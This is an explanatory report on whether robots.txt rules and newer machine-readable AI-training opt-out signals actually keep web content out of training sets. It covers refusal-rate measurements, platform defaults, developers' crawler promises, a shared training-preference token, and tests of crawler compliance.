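# Do machine-readable usage signals constrain what AI developers train on?

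## The signals, and the stages of training they are meant to reach

A machine-readable usage signal is a statement of how others may use a piece of online content, written so that software can parse it. The oldest kind still in wide use is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists which paths automated visitors may fetch. In recent years publishers, artists and technical bodies have added many newer kinds, most of them aimed at AI training. Developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, much of it from the public web, and many of the people who made that material object to this use or want payment. Publishing a signal takes very little effort, but whether it changes what goes into a training set depends on who reads it and what happens to the content afterwards.

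### Crawlers and robots.txt

Web pages usually reach a training set through a crawler, a program that fetches pages in bulk and follows their links to fetch more. With each request, the crawler can send the website a user-agent name that identifies its operator. The web's basic protocols do not verify that name, so an operator who prefers not to be recognised can send the name of an ordinary browser.

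Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, and in September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, adopted it formally as RFC 9309. As Koster (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, sets out, the file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more user-agent lines and continues with rules that allow or disallow paths. An invented newspaper might publish this one:

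```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if no group does. GPTBot and CCBot therefore follow the second group here, while a crawler that the file does not name may fetch everything outside /drafts/. A site owner who wants to refuse all AI training has difficulty doing so this way, because a new crawler follows the general rules until the owner learns its name and adds it to the file. A named group also replaces the general one rather than adding to it. If the second group contained only a rule against /archive/, GPTBot could fetch the drafts that are off limits to unnamed crawlers.

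When two rules in a group conflict, the crawler compares the path with each rule from the first character onwards and applies the matching rule with the most characters (strictly, bytes). Suppose GPTBot wants to fetch /press/launch.html. The rule "Disallow: /" matches one character and "Allow: /press/" matches seven, so GPTBot may fetch the page. Only the first rule matches /news/today.html, so GPTBot must not fetch that page. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow rule, and it may fetch any path that no rule matches. Access is the default in almost every case, but if a request for robots.txt returns a server error, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed.

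Koster states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server still sends the page to any program that requests it. To stop a crawler from getting the page, a site owner needs an access control rather than a signal, such as a password or a block on the crawler's network addresses.

### The main forms of signal

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a continuing survey by the news industry's technical standards body, counts at least ten independent mechanisms, which different organisations proposed within a short period and which do not always agree with one another. These are the main ones:

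| Signal | Where it sits | Whom it addresses | What a refusal covers | Does it follow a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules naming GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot | robots.txt | OpenAI, Anthropic or Common Crawl | Fetching by that crawler | No |
| Google-Extended | robots.txt | Google | Gemini training and grounding, after the fetch | No |
| TDMRep | A tdmrep.json file on the site, or a tag in the page | Anyone mining text and data, chiefly under EU law | Text and data mining | No |
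| Content Signals | A line in robots.txt | Any crawler operator | Search, AI input or AI training, each set separately | No |
| Content-Usage (IETF drafts) | A line in robots.txt, or an HTTP header | Any recipient | AI training, AI use or search, each set separately | No |
| noai, noimageai | An HTTP header, or a tag in the page | Any recipient | AI use of the page or its images | No |
| PLUS:DataMining | Metadata inside an image file | Anyone who processes the file | Data mining | Yes |
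| CAWG assertion | A C2PA manifest, a provenance record that accompanies the file | Anyone who processes the file | Training and data mining | Yes |

Rules that name crawlers can control how pages are used only to the extent that each name corresponds to a particular use. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot to build its search results. A third program, ChatGPT-User, is a user-triggered fetcher, meaning it visits a page because a person has asked the assistant something. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it. Anthropic divides its programs in the same way into ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, and asks site owners to opt out separately on every subdomain. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, so the crawler's name does not always show how the page will be used.

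CCBot is the crawler for Common Crawl, a non-profit public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data. A rule against CCBot affects those developers only indirectly. If Common Crawl obeys the rule, new captures of the site stay out of the archive, so developers can't get them there. IPTC tracks 63 AI-related user-agent names across the industry, so a site that refuses crawlers one at a time has many names to list.

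Site owners can use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to control whether Google may train future Gemini models on a page and whether it may use the page for grounding, which means retrieving it when answering a question. Google sends no requests under this name, and its existing crawlers still fetch the page as usual. The entry does not affect whether the page is included in Google Search. A name like this, which stands for a use rather than a program, is called a policy token. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that four large developers backed a shared policy token for AI training in October 2026. Site owners can't tell from their logs whether a developer respects a refusal made this way, because the crawler visits either way.

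TDMRep, the text and data mining reservation protocol, grew out of Article 4(3) of a 2019 European copyright directive, which lets rightholders reserve their works from mining. Content Signals, from Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, adds a line to robots.txt with up to three settings (search, ai-input and ai-train), each set to yes or no. The noai tag began in 2022 as a policy of DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, and no standards body has adopted it.

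Some older tags have acquired a second meaning. Site owners used "noarchive" for decades to control how search engines displayed their pages, and Microsoft later began to treat it as a limit on its AI products as well. IPTC counts such tags separately, because a publisher who set one years ago may not have intended it to restrict AI use.

### The IETF's attempt at a common language

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to replace this patchwork with one vocabulary. The group expected to finish that September, but when it called for final comments, several participants raised fundamental objections. The most telling one, as the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts, was that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Refusing "AI" is rather like refusing the use of the Python programming language, and search engines use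 AI at many points in their own processing. The group then rebuilt its categories around purposes.

The vocabulary has changed since then. The September 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training, labelled train-ai, as using an asset "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". A second category, ai-use, covers giving content to such a model as input when the user has not supplied it directly, which includes most grounding. The third, search, covers applications that point users to the source with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but not a summary. It overrides the other two, so a site that refuses training but allows search still allows the training of models that serve only the search application. The December 2025 version (Keller and Thomson, 2025) limited the training category to "foundation models",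 meaning large general-purpose models. The working group has not reached consensus on the newer wording either, so exactly what a refusal covers could change again.

A recipient assigns each category a value of allowed, disallowed or unknown. If no preference is stated for a category, its value is "unknown", and the draft lets the recipient decide what to do. If statements about the same asset conflict, the most restrictive one applies.

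A companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), offers two ways to attach these statements to content. They can go in a header, which is a line of metadata that the server sends with the page, or in a new robots.txt rule. In both, a refusal of training is written "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". Allow and disallow rules still govern whether a crawler may fetch a page, and the Content-Usage rule governs what its operator may do with the page later.

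In the drafters' example, a site refuses training in general, permits it under /ai-ok/, and bars crawlers from /never/. Crawlers may fetch both /test and /ai-ok/test, but the site permits training only on the second. They may not fetch /never/test, and no usage preference applies to that page. The drafters presumably saw no need for one, since a compliant crawler never holds the page. A copy obtained elsewhere therefore carries no stated preference from the original site.

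Keller and Thomson state that whoever receives a preference can choose whether to follow it. Few sites have tested whether recipients do. In August 2026, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page where the website-analysis company tracks the proposal, reported deployment only in Keller and Thomson's own demonstrations.

### Signals for an address and signals for a work

The last column of the table above matters more than differences in syntax. A robots.txt rule, a header or a page tag is a location-based signal, which applies only to what one server delivers at one web address and not to copies of the work elsewhere. Metadata inside an image file is a work-based signal, which stays with the file when it is copied unless a program strips it out during an upload or conversion. The noai header is part of one server's response, so IPTC seems to overstate its reach by listing it among the signals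 that travel with an image. When somebody saves the picture and posts it on another site, the new server sends its own headers.

Whoever runs the server also controls location-based signals. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server, and a novelist or freelance photographer often has no say in what that file contains. Work-based signals could give authors more control, and they don't have to be stored inside the work's file. Illyes and Thomson describe registries, databases that link a preference to an identifier for the content. Such a registry could in principle identify a work wherever it appeared. The problem of attaching a signal to a work also affects Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels, which Indigenous communities use to state their protocols for cultural material.

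Plain text has no standard way to carry embedded metadata, as Illyes and Thomson point out. A photograph can carry an opt-out in its metadata, but a paragraph copied from one page to another carries only its words. Work-based signals therefore work worst for text, the material language models mostly learn from.

### How content travels into a model

Developers obtain training data in several ways, but they receive a site's signal directly only when they crawl the site themselves. Their crawler requests the site's robots.txt file, and the developers can see from the response what the site disallows.

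A developer that uses a bulk archive such as Common Crawl does not visit the site itself. It downloads pages that the archive's crawler collected earlier, under the archive's own name. Purchased data and datasets scraped by third parties put another organisation between the site and the developer, and the files may or may not list the addresses the text came from. Licensed data comes with a contract, and Keller and Thomson expect a contract that expressly permits a use to prevail over a signal that refuses it. A newspaper can therefore refuse every crawler in robots.txt and still legitimately appear in a training set because it sold the rights. User data is what people type or upload, and an article pasted into a chat arrives without an address or a header. Most book collections, whether scanned from paper or downloaded as files, have no source website whose robots.txt could apply.

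After pages are collected, software extracts the readable text from each one and discards the menus, the markup and, unless someone has arranged to keep them, any tags and headers that held a signal. Filters then remove spam, low-quality passages and text in unwanted languages. Deduplication usually keeps one copy of each set of identical or nearly identical documents. The developer mixes the remaining text in chosen proportions, and training adjusts the model's parameters to predict it.

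A refusal that covers use rather than fetching, such as Google-Extended or train-ai=n, has to take effect during this processing, after the developer has obtained the page and before a model is trained on it. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, reminds site owners that a block affects only future training, and Anthropic likewise says that refusing ClaudeBot covers a site's "future materials".

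### What it means for a signal to constrain

A signal constrains a developer to the extent that the developer's training set lacks content it would have contained if the signal had never existed and everything else had stayed the same. A signal has not constrained a developer that drops one copy of an article but trains on an identical copy from another address, because the training set still contains the same content.

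T₀ is a counterfactual that nobody can inspect, so a page's absence from a training set is, by itself, weak evidence that a signal worked. The crawler might never have found the page, a paywall might have blocked it, or a quality filter might have discarded the text. A page's presence can also mislead, when a refusal leads to a paid licence. The signal has then changed who gets paid, perhaps by a great deal, but has not kept the text out of the model.

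For a refusal to keep a work out of training, five links have to hold, and they have to hold for every copy within the developer's reach:

1. The signal is expressed. Somebody who controls the copy publishes a refusal that covers it.
2. The signal is read. The collecting program looks for a signal of that form. As Keller and Thomson note, a recipient remains ignorant of preferences in forms it has not implemented.
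3. The signal is obeyed at the fetch. The crawler leaves the page alone if the signal refuses fetching. If it refuses training only, the crawler may take the page, and everything rests on the next two links.
4. The signal is carried along. The refusal stays with the content through storage, resale, text extraction and deduplication.
5. The signal is applied at training. The developer removes the content before the model learns from it.

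Collection compliance means not fetching, or not keeping, content covered by an opt-out signal. Training compliance means not training on that content, however the developer obtained it. A developer can achieve collection compliance without training compliance, as the following hypothetical case shows.

### One article in three copies

In March 2024 a local newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, publishes an article about ferry timetables. A regional news portal reprints it the same day under a syndication agreement. In May a public web archive captures the Gazette's page. In January 2025 the Gazette changes its robots.txt to disallow the archive's crawler and every AI training crawler it can name. In 2026 a developer assembles a training set from its own crawl and the archive's past captures.

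The system works at the Gazette's own address. The developer's crawler requests robots.txt, finds its name above "Disallow: /", and leaves without collecting a page. The first three links hold, so the other two are not needed.

The portal's robots.txt contains no rule about AI. The crawler reads it correctly and fetches the article. The refusal is lost at the first step because nobody expressed it at this address, and nobody disobeys a signal at any later step.

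For the archived copy, the signal also fails at the first link, because it came too late. The Gazette had refused nothing when the archive's crawler visited in May 2024, and under the rule that Illyes and Thomson propose, the preference that counts is the one in force when the page is fetched. The Gazette's later change stops new captures but does not remove the old one. If the Gazette had already been sending a train-ai=n header in May 2024, the archive could have stored it with the page, and the refusal would more likely have been lost at the fourth link, when the developer took a text-only version. A careful developer could check every archived address against the site's current robots.txt before training, which would catch the archived copy but not the one on the portal.

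Deduplication then finds two matching copies of the article and keeps one, so the model trains on it. Without the Gazette's refusal, the developer would have collected three copies and still kept one. T₁ and T₀ therefore have the same content, and the refusal does not constrain training at all, even though the Gazette's logs show that the crawler complied fully.

Deduplication was also the only stage at which the refusal could have spread to the other copies. If the developer had held the Gazette's version with its refusal attached, and had treated all three matching texts as a single asset, the rule that the most restrictive preference applies would have excluded them all. The developer did not hold that version because its crawler had obeyed robots.txt. A Content-Usage rule that permitted fetching but refused training would have let the developer obtain it. But the drafts do not require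 anyone to match copies this way, so the Gazette would have had to let the developer fetch its article with no guarantee that this would keep the article out of the model.

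## What websites declare and what AI developers promise

Most websites publish no machine-readable refusal for AI developers to obey. Estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to well over half, mainly because researchers have counted very different kinds of site.

### How many sites refuse

Shayne Longpre and colleagues made the first large measurement of websites' crawling restrictions in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). The study is now useful mainly as a record of how the refusals began. They audited about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the well-known training collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and traced how each site's robots.txt and terms of service had changed over time. In the year from 2023 to 2024, full restrictions spread to at least 5% of the text in C4, and to at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service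 restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

C4 consists of pages that Common Crawl captured in April 2019. These refusals came years later and removed nothing from it. The percentages are the share a developer would have lost by collecting the same pages again in 2024 and obeying the sites' rules at that time.

Longpre and colleagues also found that refusals were concentrated on the sites with the most text. Of the 2,000 domains that contributed most to the collections, 26.5% had restrictive robots.txt rules, against 3.4% of domains drawn at random. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites those figures as a reason to stop relying on samples of prominent sites. Its much broader count, made in October 2026, covers every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl recorded from July to September, with some additions for Poland. Of those sites, 3,445,751 responded.

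A site counted as refusing if it had a TDMRep reservation, a robots.txt group that blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, a Content Signals line against training, a noai tag, or a plain-language refusal in one of a few standard files. By this measure, 45,837 sites (1.33%) refused. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda excluded sites that blocked all crawlers without mentioning AI, and including them would raise the range only to 1.19–4.03%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the list of sites came from Common Crawl and so misses many that block its crawler.

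Sites on the Tranco list, a ranking of the web's most visited domains, refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country, and 31.3% of the German sites in the global top 10,000 refused. News publishers refuse more often still. Among the earlier results Lawenda collects, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, and a 2026 comparison found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. If developers obeyed all these rules and had no other source for the text, they would lose a much larger share of reliable journalism than of misinformation.

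The share of popular sites that disallow AI crawlers was growing more slowly by late 2024. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) followed 51,605 sites that had stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two years. Over 10% came to disallow AI crawlers by name, and most of these did so in a surge after AI companies announced the crawlers' names. A few sites later removed their restrictions, and the researchers suggest this was probably because they had signed licensing deals. A small but growing number explicitly invited AI crawlers.

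Robots.txt rules that name crawlers and Content Signals lines together account for more than 93% of refusals in each of Lawenda's five countries. TDMRep is the main form for at most 1.73%, and the crawl found 1 to 173 domains per country using it to refuse. The noai tag is about as rare, and Liu and colleagues found it on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024. Terms of service that specifically refuse mining or AI training are rarer still, appearing on an estimated 0.005% to 0.092% of sites. This is compatible with the 45% in *Consent in Crisis* because that paper counted any restriction on crawling and weighted sites by how much text they had supplied.

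Many refusals also have gaps. Among sites that refuse by naming crawlers, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, name only one company's crawlers, which leaves every other developer free to fetch the pages. Only 18% (in Hungary) to 53% (in Poland) also block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The rest still allow Common Crawl to make copies that the refused developers can download.

### Whose choice a signal expresses

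Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, thousands of Czech and Slovak online shops began refusing AI training, probably without most of their owners doing anything. The shops run on Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that writes its customers' robots.txt files. Shoptet had added a setting that by default allows search, disallows AI training and leaves AI answers unset. Lawenda compared archived copies of 25 shops' files and found that the new line had appeared in 23 of them in those weeks. A trial shop opened in November had the same values preselected.

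Lawenda calls this delegated consent, meaning a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. To find out how common it is, the study matched each robots.txt file against known templates from platforms and hosting companies. These vendors' defaults account for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Without the Shoptet template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming that those shops would otherwise have published no refusal. Czech site owners therefore don't seem much more opposed to AI training than German ones. The gap between the two countries' refusal rates shrinks from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33 after controlling for each site's platform.

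The four vendors for which Lawenda could measure the reach of a setting differ enormously:

| Vendor | How the refusal is set | Share of the vendor's sites that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (shops, Poland) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (shops, Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
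| Squarespace (website builder) | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

This comparison is uncontrolled, since people who run shops on IdoSell may differ from people who build portfolios on Squarespace. But only an implausibly large difference in customers could produce a gap this size, and the sudden change at Shoptet can't have come from a change in its customers. The Cloudflare figure understates Cloudflare's influence. Since July 2025, the company has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers in its network, and those blocks don't appear in the files the study collected.

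Even refusals that look individually written are often generated by software. Lawenda classed 42% of Polish refusals, 51% of Hungarian ones and 58% of German ones as files written for one site, but 43% of the files in this class looked machine-generated on inspection. Ignoring trivial differences, such as blank lines and the site's own name, reduces the share of all sites with a unique refusal to between 0.23% and 0.44%.

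A line of robots.txt may matter to the platform that writes it, the person who runs the site, and whoever owns the rights in the content. A shop's product photographs, for example, may belong to a manufacturer who has never seen the shop's settings page. European law gives the right of refusal to the rightholder, and Lawenda considers it an open legal question whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

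If a developer obeys the Shoptet line, the shops' pages stay out of its training data whether or not their owners ever thought about the matter. That one product decision then has more effect than all the individually written refusals in the country. A developer that would rather not obey can say, with some justification, that the content's owners never refused anything. But owners of shops on a platform that writes no such line didn't choose to leave them open to AI crawlers either, so if a default refusal is weak evidence of what an owner wants, the absence of a refusal is weak evidence too.

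Platforms could make the signals easier to interpret. Lawenda compares three designs: a default that the platform discloses to its users, a question at signup, and no default at all. A default reaches the most sites. A question gets an explicit answer from the site owner, which a developer would find much harder to dismiss than a default, although the owner may not hold the rights. Having no default respects owners' autonomy in principle, but hardly any of them would act, judging by the bottom two rows of the table.

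### Artists who have never heard of robots.txt

At least for artists, those low figures may not mean that most owners are content for developers to train on their material. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, although most didn't trust AI companies to respect it.

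For many of these artists, knowing about robots.txt would not have been enough, because artists often publish portfolios through a hosting service that decides whether customers can edit the file. From the survey and measurements of more than 1,100 artists' websites, Liu and colleagues conclude that individual artists often lack the technical means to add rules for AI crawlers to the file. Squarespace offers a simple switch for this, but few of its customers use it, so the barrier isn't always technical.

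Visual artists have been among the most vocal opponents of AI training, so other people with small websites are probably no better informed. Some may also leave their sites open on purpose. A local business may want AI assistants to recommend it, and Lawenda points out that owners may not refuse because they want to remain visible. The prevalence figures alone don't show whether owners who haven't refused are willing to allow training, unaware of the signals or unable to use them.

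### What developers promise about their crawlers

Most large developers say publicly that they respect robots.txt, at least for some of their programs. Liu and colleagues recorded what the companies promised in their documentation for each crawler or token. The table shows their findings for the larger companies, with later changes at OpenAI and Anthropic added. A dash means they listed no program of that kind for the company.

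| Company | Training | Search | User-triggered fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot: promises to respect robots.txt | OAI-SearchBot: promises | ChatGPT-User: promised in 2025, but OpenAI now warns that the rules may not apply |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot: promises | Claude-SearchBot: sites can opt out | Claude-User: sites can opt out |
| Google | Google-Extended: promises | – | – |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended: promises | Applebot: promises | – |
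| Meta | FacebookBot: promises; Meta-ExternalAgent: no statement found | – | Meta-ExternalFetcher: does not promise |
| Amazon | – | Amazonbot: promises | – |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot: promises | – |
| ByteDance | Bytespider: no statement found | – | – |

The promises are firmest for training crawlers and weakest for user-triggered fetchers. Companies tend to treat a fetch requested by a user as the user's visit rather than the company's. But a page that an assistant fetches becomes part of a conversation, and Liu and colleagues point out that if the company trains on its users' chat logs, the page could reach a model even if the training crawler never visited the site.

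OpenAI's change of position on ChatGPT-User shows how easily a company can change these promises by rewriting its documentation. A site owner who relied on the old wording may not hear of the change. Site owners also cannot use their server logs to check that pages collected for search stay out of training.

These promises also apply only to particular crawlers. OpenAI's commitment covers what GPTBot fetches, but not a copy of the same article that OpenAI gets from Common Crawl or a purchased dataset, so the documentation mostly promises collection compliance. Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended come closer to training compliance because they govern how Google and Apple use pages they already hold, but only pages that their own crawlers fetched.

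### Media Manager

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works to the company and say whether it could use them in training. OpenAI planned for the tool to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, and aimed to have it ready by 2025.

Such a tool would have been a work-based signal. An illustrator could have registered a picture once and had OpenAI exclude every copy it recognised, including copies on websites whose robots.txt the illustrator could not edit. It would also have covered the case in which a newspaper refuses every crawler but a developer trains a model on syndicated copies of its articles.

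TechCrunch reported in early January 2025 that OpenAI had missed its own deadline for releasing Media Manager. OpenAI's next major control for training, announced on 30 October 2026 in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, was a location-based signal in robots.txt. The announcement didn't mention Media Manager. The signal is far easier to build than that tool, but it leaves the illustrator dependent on whoever runs each site.

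### One refusal addressed to every developer

That control is the shared policy token. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification to the IETF on the same day, as Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, sets out. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
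Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

With this group, a site owner refuses AI training on every page except those under /press/, for which the owner states a preference in favour of training. Where both lines match a page, the longer match applies, as usual in robots.txt. Kelley adds no new commands or grammar to robots.txt. The group does not restrict crawling, so a developer may fetch every page on the site but should not train on those outside /press/.

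Old syntax is reused for a practical reason. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise. The IETF working group's proposal, the Content-Usage rule, requires crawler operators to update their software to handle a new kind of line. Existing software can already parse Kelley's group, and a crawler that doesn't recognise the token treats it as another crawler's name and ignores the group.

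An asterisk group never matches the token. This restriction is sensible because many old files allow all crawlers to fetch everything, and if the asterisk covered the token, the owners of those sites would be treated as having declared support for AI training. Similarly, a shop that blocks crawlers from its checkout pages to avoid useless traffic would appear to object to training on them.

The restriction also means that, as Sasson puts it, no existing robots.txt rule counts as a shared training preference. A site that blocks every crawler with an asterisk group has not refused training in this sense, and neither has a site that names fifty AI crawlers individually. If the required group is missing, the site has stated no shared preference. The IETF vocabulary, from which Kelley takes the definition of training, treats an unstated preference as "unknown", which leaves developers free to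 train, subject to their existing controls and the law.

Almost nobody has written the group so far. Judging by the figures for Shoptet and Squarespace, its spread will depend mostly on whether platforms include it in their templates, and a few platforms could add more refusals in a month than individual site owners have written in three years.

### How the four companies will read the token

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said that they will support the token, but they have not promised the same thing.

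| Company | When support starts | What the company will take a refusal to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | AI training, with separate settings for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and also grounding in Gemini, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" from 30 October 2026 | Training of foundational generative models |
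| Anthropic | No date; work has begun | AI training, as Kelley defines it |

By the end of October, none of the four companies had said it was already honouring the token. In a message to the working group's mailing list, quoted by Rijo, Kelley said that Anthropic "has already started implementing support" but gave no date for when it would take effect. Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that all four companies have committed to deploy support by 2027, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own statements are less firm.

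Google interprets the token most broadly. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an announcement by Google's John Mueller that Google will treat the token as though the site had disallowed Google-Extended. A refusal will therefore also cover grounding in Gemini Apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google-Extended has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search.

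Suppose the Harbour Gazette, the invented newspaper whose ferry article appeared at three addresses, wants to refuse training but still have AI assistants cite its reporting. Microsoft lets it do both. With Google, adding the shared token removes its articles from the material that Gemini Apps can retrieve and link to. Explicitly allowing Google-Extended restores them, but also appears to permit training. Google has a separate switch for AI features in Search, but PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that it does not affect training. Google therefore offers the Gazette no setting that refuses only training.

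OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls, so a site can still block GPTBot whether or not it adds the token. The company calls its support voluntary and expects to keep adapting its practices as the discussions develop. It has left the details of how it will implement the signal for a later announcement.

### Microsoft retires an older signal

Microsoft is going further than the others in one respect, because it will let publishers set separate preferences, page by page, for training and for grounding (the use of content in AI answers). Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, describes three settings. The first allows or refuses training, the second allows or refuses grounding, and the third limits grounding to Microsoft's own AI products, excluding the grounding service it provides to other companies. None of them affects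 a site's ordinary ranking in Bing.

These settings replace the AI meaning that Microsoft had attached to two old page tags. Under the guidelines that Search Engine Journal reported, noarchive kept a page out of Copilot's answers altogether, while nocache limited Copilot to the address, title and a short excerpt. Reports of when this ends can seem to conflict because Microsoft has set several dates:

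- On 15 December 2026, temporary grounding controls become available in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's dashboard for site owners, to eligible sites that use the old tags.
- On 1 February 2027, Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March 2027, sites that rely on the old tags lose their restrictions on AI use unless they have set the new preferences.
- On 30 September 2027, the temporary grounding controls expire.

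If a publisher with noarchive on its pages takes no action by 1 March, Microsoft will stop treating those pages as closed to AI. Many publishers may never have meant noarchive as a statement about AI, but those who did now have to notice an announcement on the Bing blog and act on it. The meaning of a voluntary signal depends on its recipient, and Microsoft is changing how it interprets this one with about four months' notice.

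### The case against the token

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, objects first to how the companies and the press presented the token. It is not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, more than 1,000 arrive each year, and the working group had not yet considered this one when the companies announced it. Cooper also doubts OpenAI's claim that the announcement strengthens its "continued participation" in the standards work, to which the company has contributed very little. Some coverage was wrong. The headline of TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* credits the plan to OpenAI and describes it as a way to opt out of scraping, although the article itself explains that the token governs how content is used, not whether bots can fetch it.

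The lack of formal status may not matter much. If the companies that run the largest search engines and AI services all read the token, site owners will use it, and Cooper accepts that it could become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. This would help publishers who want something that works soon, but four companies that receive the signal would have settled its form before the group that includes publishers had a chance to discuss it.

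Cooper's more serious objection is to what the companies left out. After long and heated argument, the working group has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, but Kelley's draft has no token for it. Google and Microsoft, which together have nearly the whole web search market, could have offered sites a simple way to allow search while refusing training. Much of the industry's interest has also moved from training to inference, when a finished model answers questions, often using fresh pages from the web. Refusing only training therefore does little for a publisher that loses readers to AI answers.

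Google's reply, in effect, is that publishers may as well have the definition of training now, since it is ready and the others are still under discussion. That is partly fair, because a missing search token doesn't weaken a training refusal. But it does discourage publishers from refusing, particularly at Google, where refusing training reduces their visibility.

Google told Schwartz that it was acting on feedback from publishers, civil society and regulators, and it describes the token as consistent with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes* that eight days earlier, Google had published a video explaining that robots.txt covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content afterwards. Both positions can be true, since robots.txt on its own doesn't cover use. But a site owner who followed Google's advice in October would have had no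 reason to expect a training control in that file.

Meta was not among the four companies that announced support. It already promised less in its documentation than its rivals did. Liu and colleagues could find no statement on whether Meta-ExternalAgent, one of its training crawlers, respects robots.txt. Publishers that want to refuse Meta, or any other developer outside the four, still have to name each of its crawlers individually.

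It is unclear which copies of a page the four developers that did sign up will apply a refusal to. Microsoft has promised to honour preferences as it crawls, which suggests that a page it fetched in January 2027 keeps its old status until the crawler returns. OpenAI has not said whether a refusal will apply to pages it already holds, or to copies of them that it obtained from an archive or a data seller. If it doesn't, OpenAI could still train on the web archive's May 2024 capture of the ferry article, even if the Gazette added the token on the first day.

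## Controlled experiments on crawlers

Anyone with a website can test whether a developer keeps its promise to respect robots.txt. They block the developer's crawler in that file, wait for it to visit, and check the server log for requests the file prohibited. In such tests since 2024, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed off sites whose robots.txt blocked them completely. User-triggered fetchers have complied much less often, and the behavior of OpenAI's has varied between tests.

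### Four versions of one file

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt of a busy university website every two weeks. The first version served as a baseline. The second set a waiting time between requests, using an old instruction that the formal standard does not include. The third allowed crawlers into only one part of the site, and the fourth disallowed them entirely. The researchers could then compare each crawler's behavior under a rule with its behavior before that rule existed.

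They scored each crawler with a compliance ratio, the share of its recorded behaviour that followed the rule in force. For the delay rule, this is the share of gaps between successive requests that were at least as long as the delay set in robots.txt. For the partial rule, it is the share of requests that went to the permitted part of the site. Under a full refusal, a crawler may fetch only robots.txt, so the ratio is the share of requests that were for that file.

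PerplexityBot scored 0.202 on this last measure. A crawler would get that score if it made 1,000 requests, 202 of them for robots.txt and 798 for pages that the file had closed (202 ÷ 1,000 = 0.202). That is about four forbidden pages for every look at the file. The same arithmetic gives the right-hand column here:

| Crawler | Ratio under full refusal | Forbidden pages fetched per request for robots.txt |
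|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 1.000 | 0 |
| GPTBot | 1.000 | 0 |
| Amazonbot | 1.000 | 0 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.202 | About 4 |
| Applebot | 0.043 | About 22 |
| Bytespider | 0.028 | About 35 |

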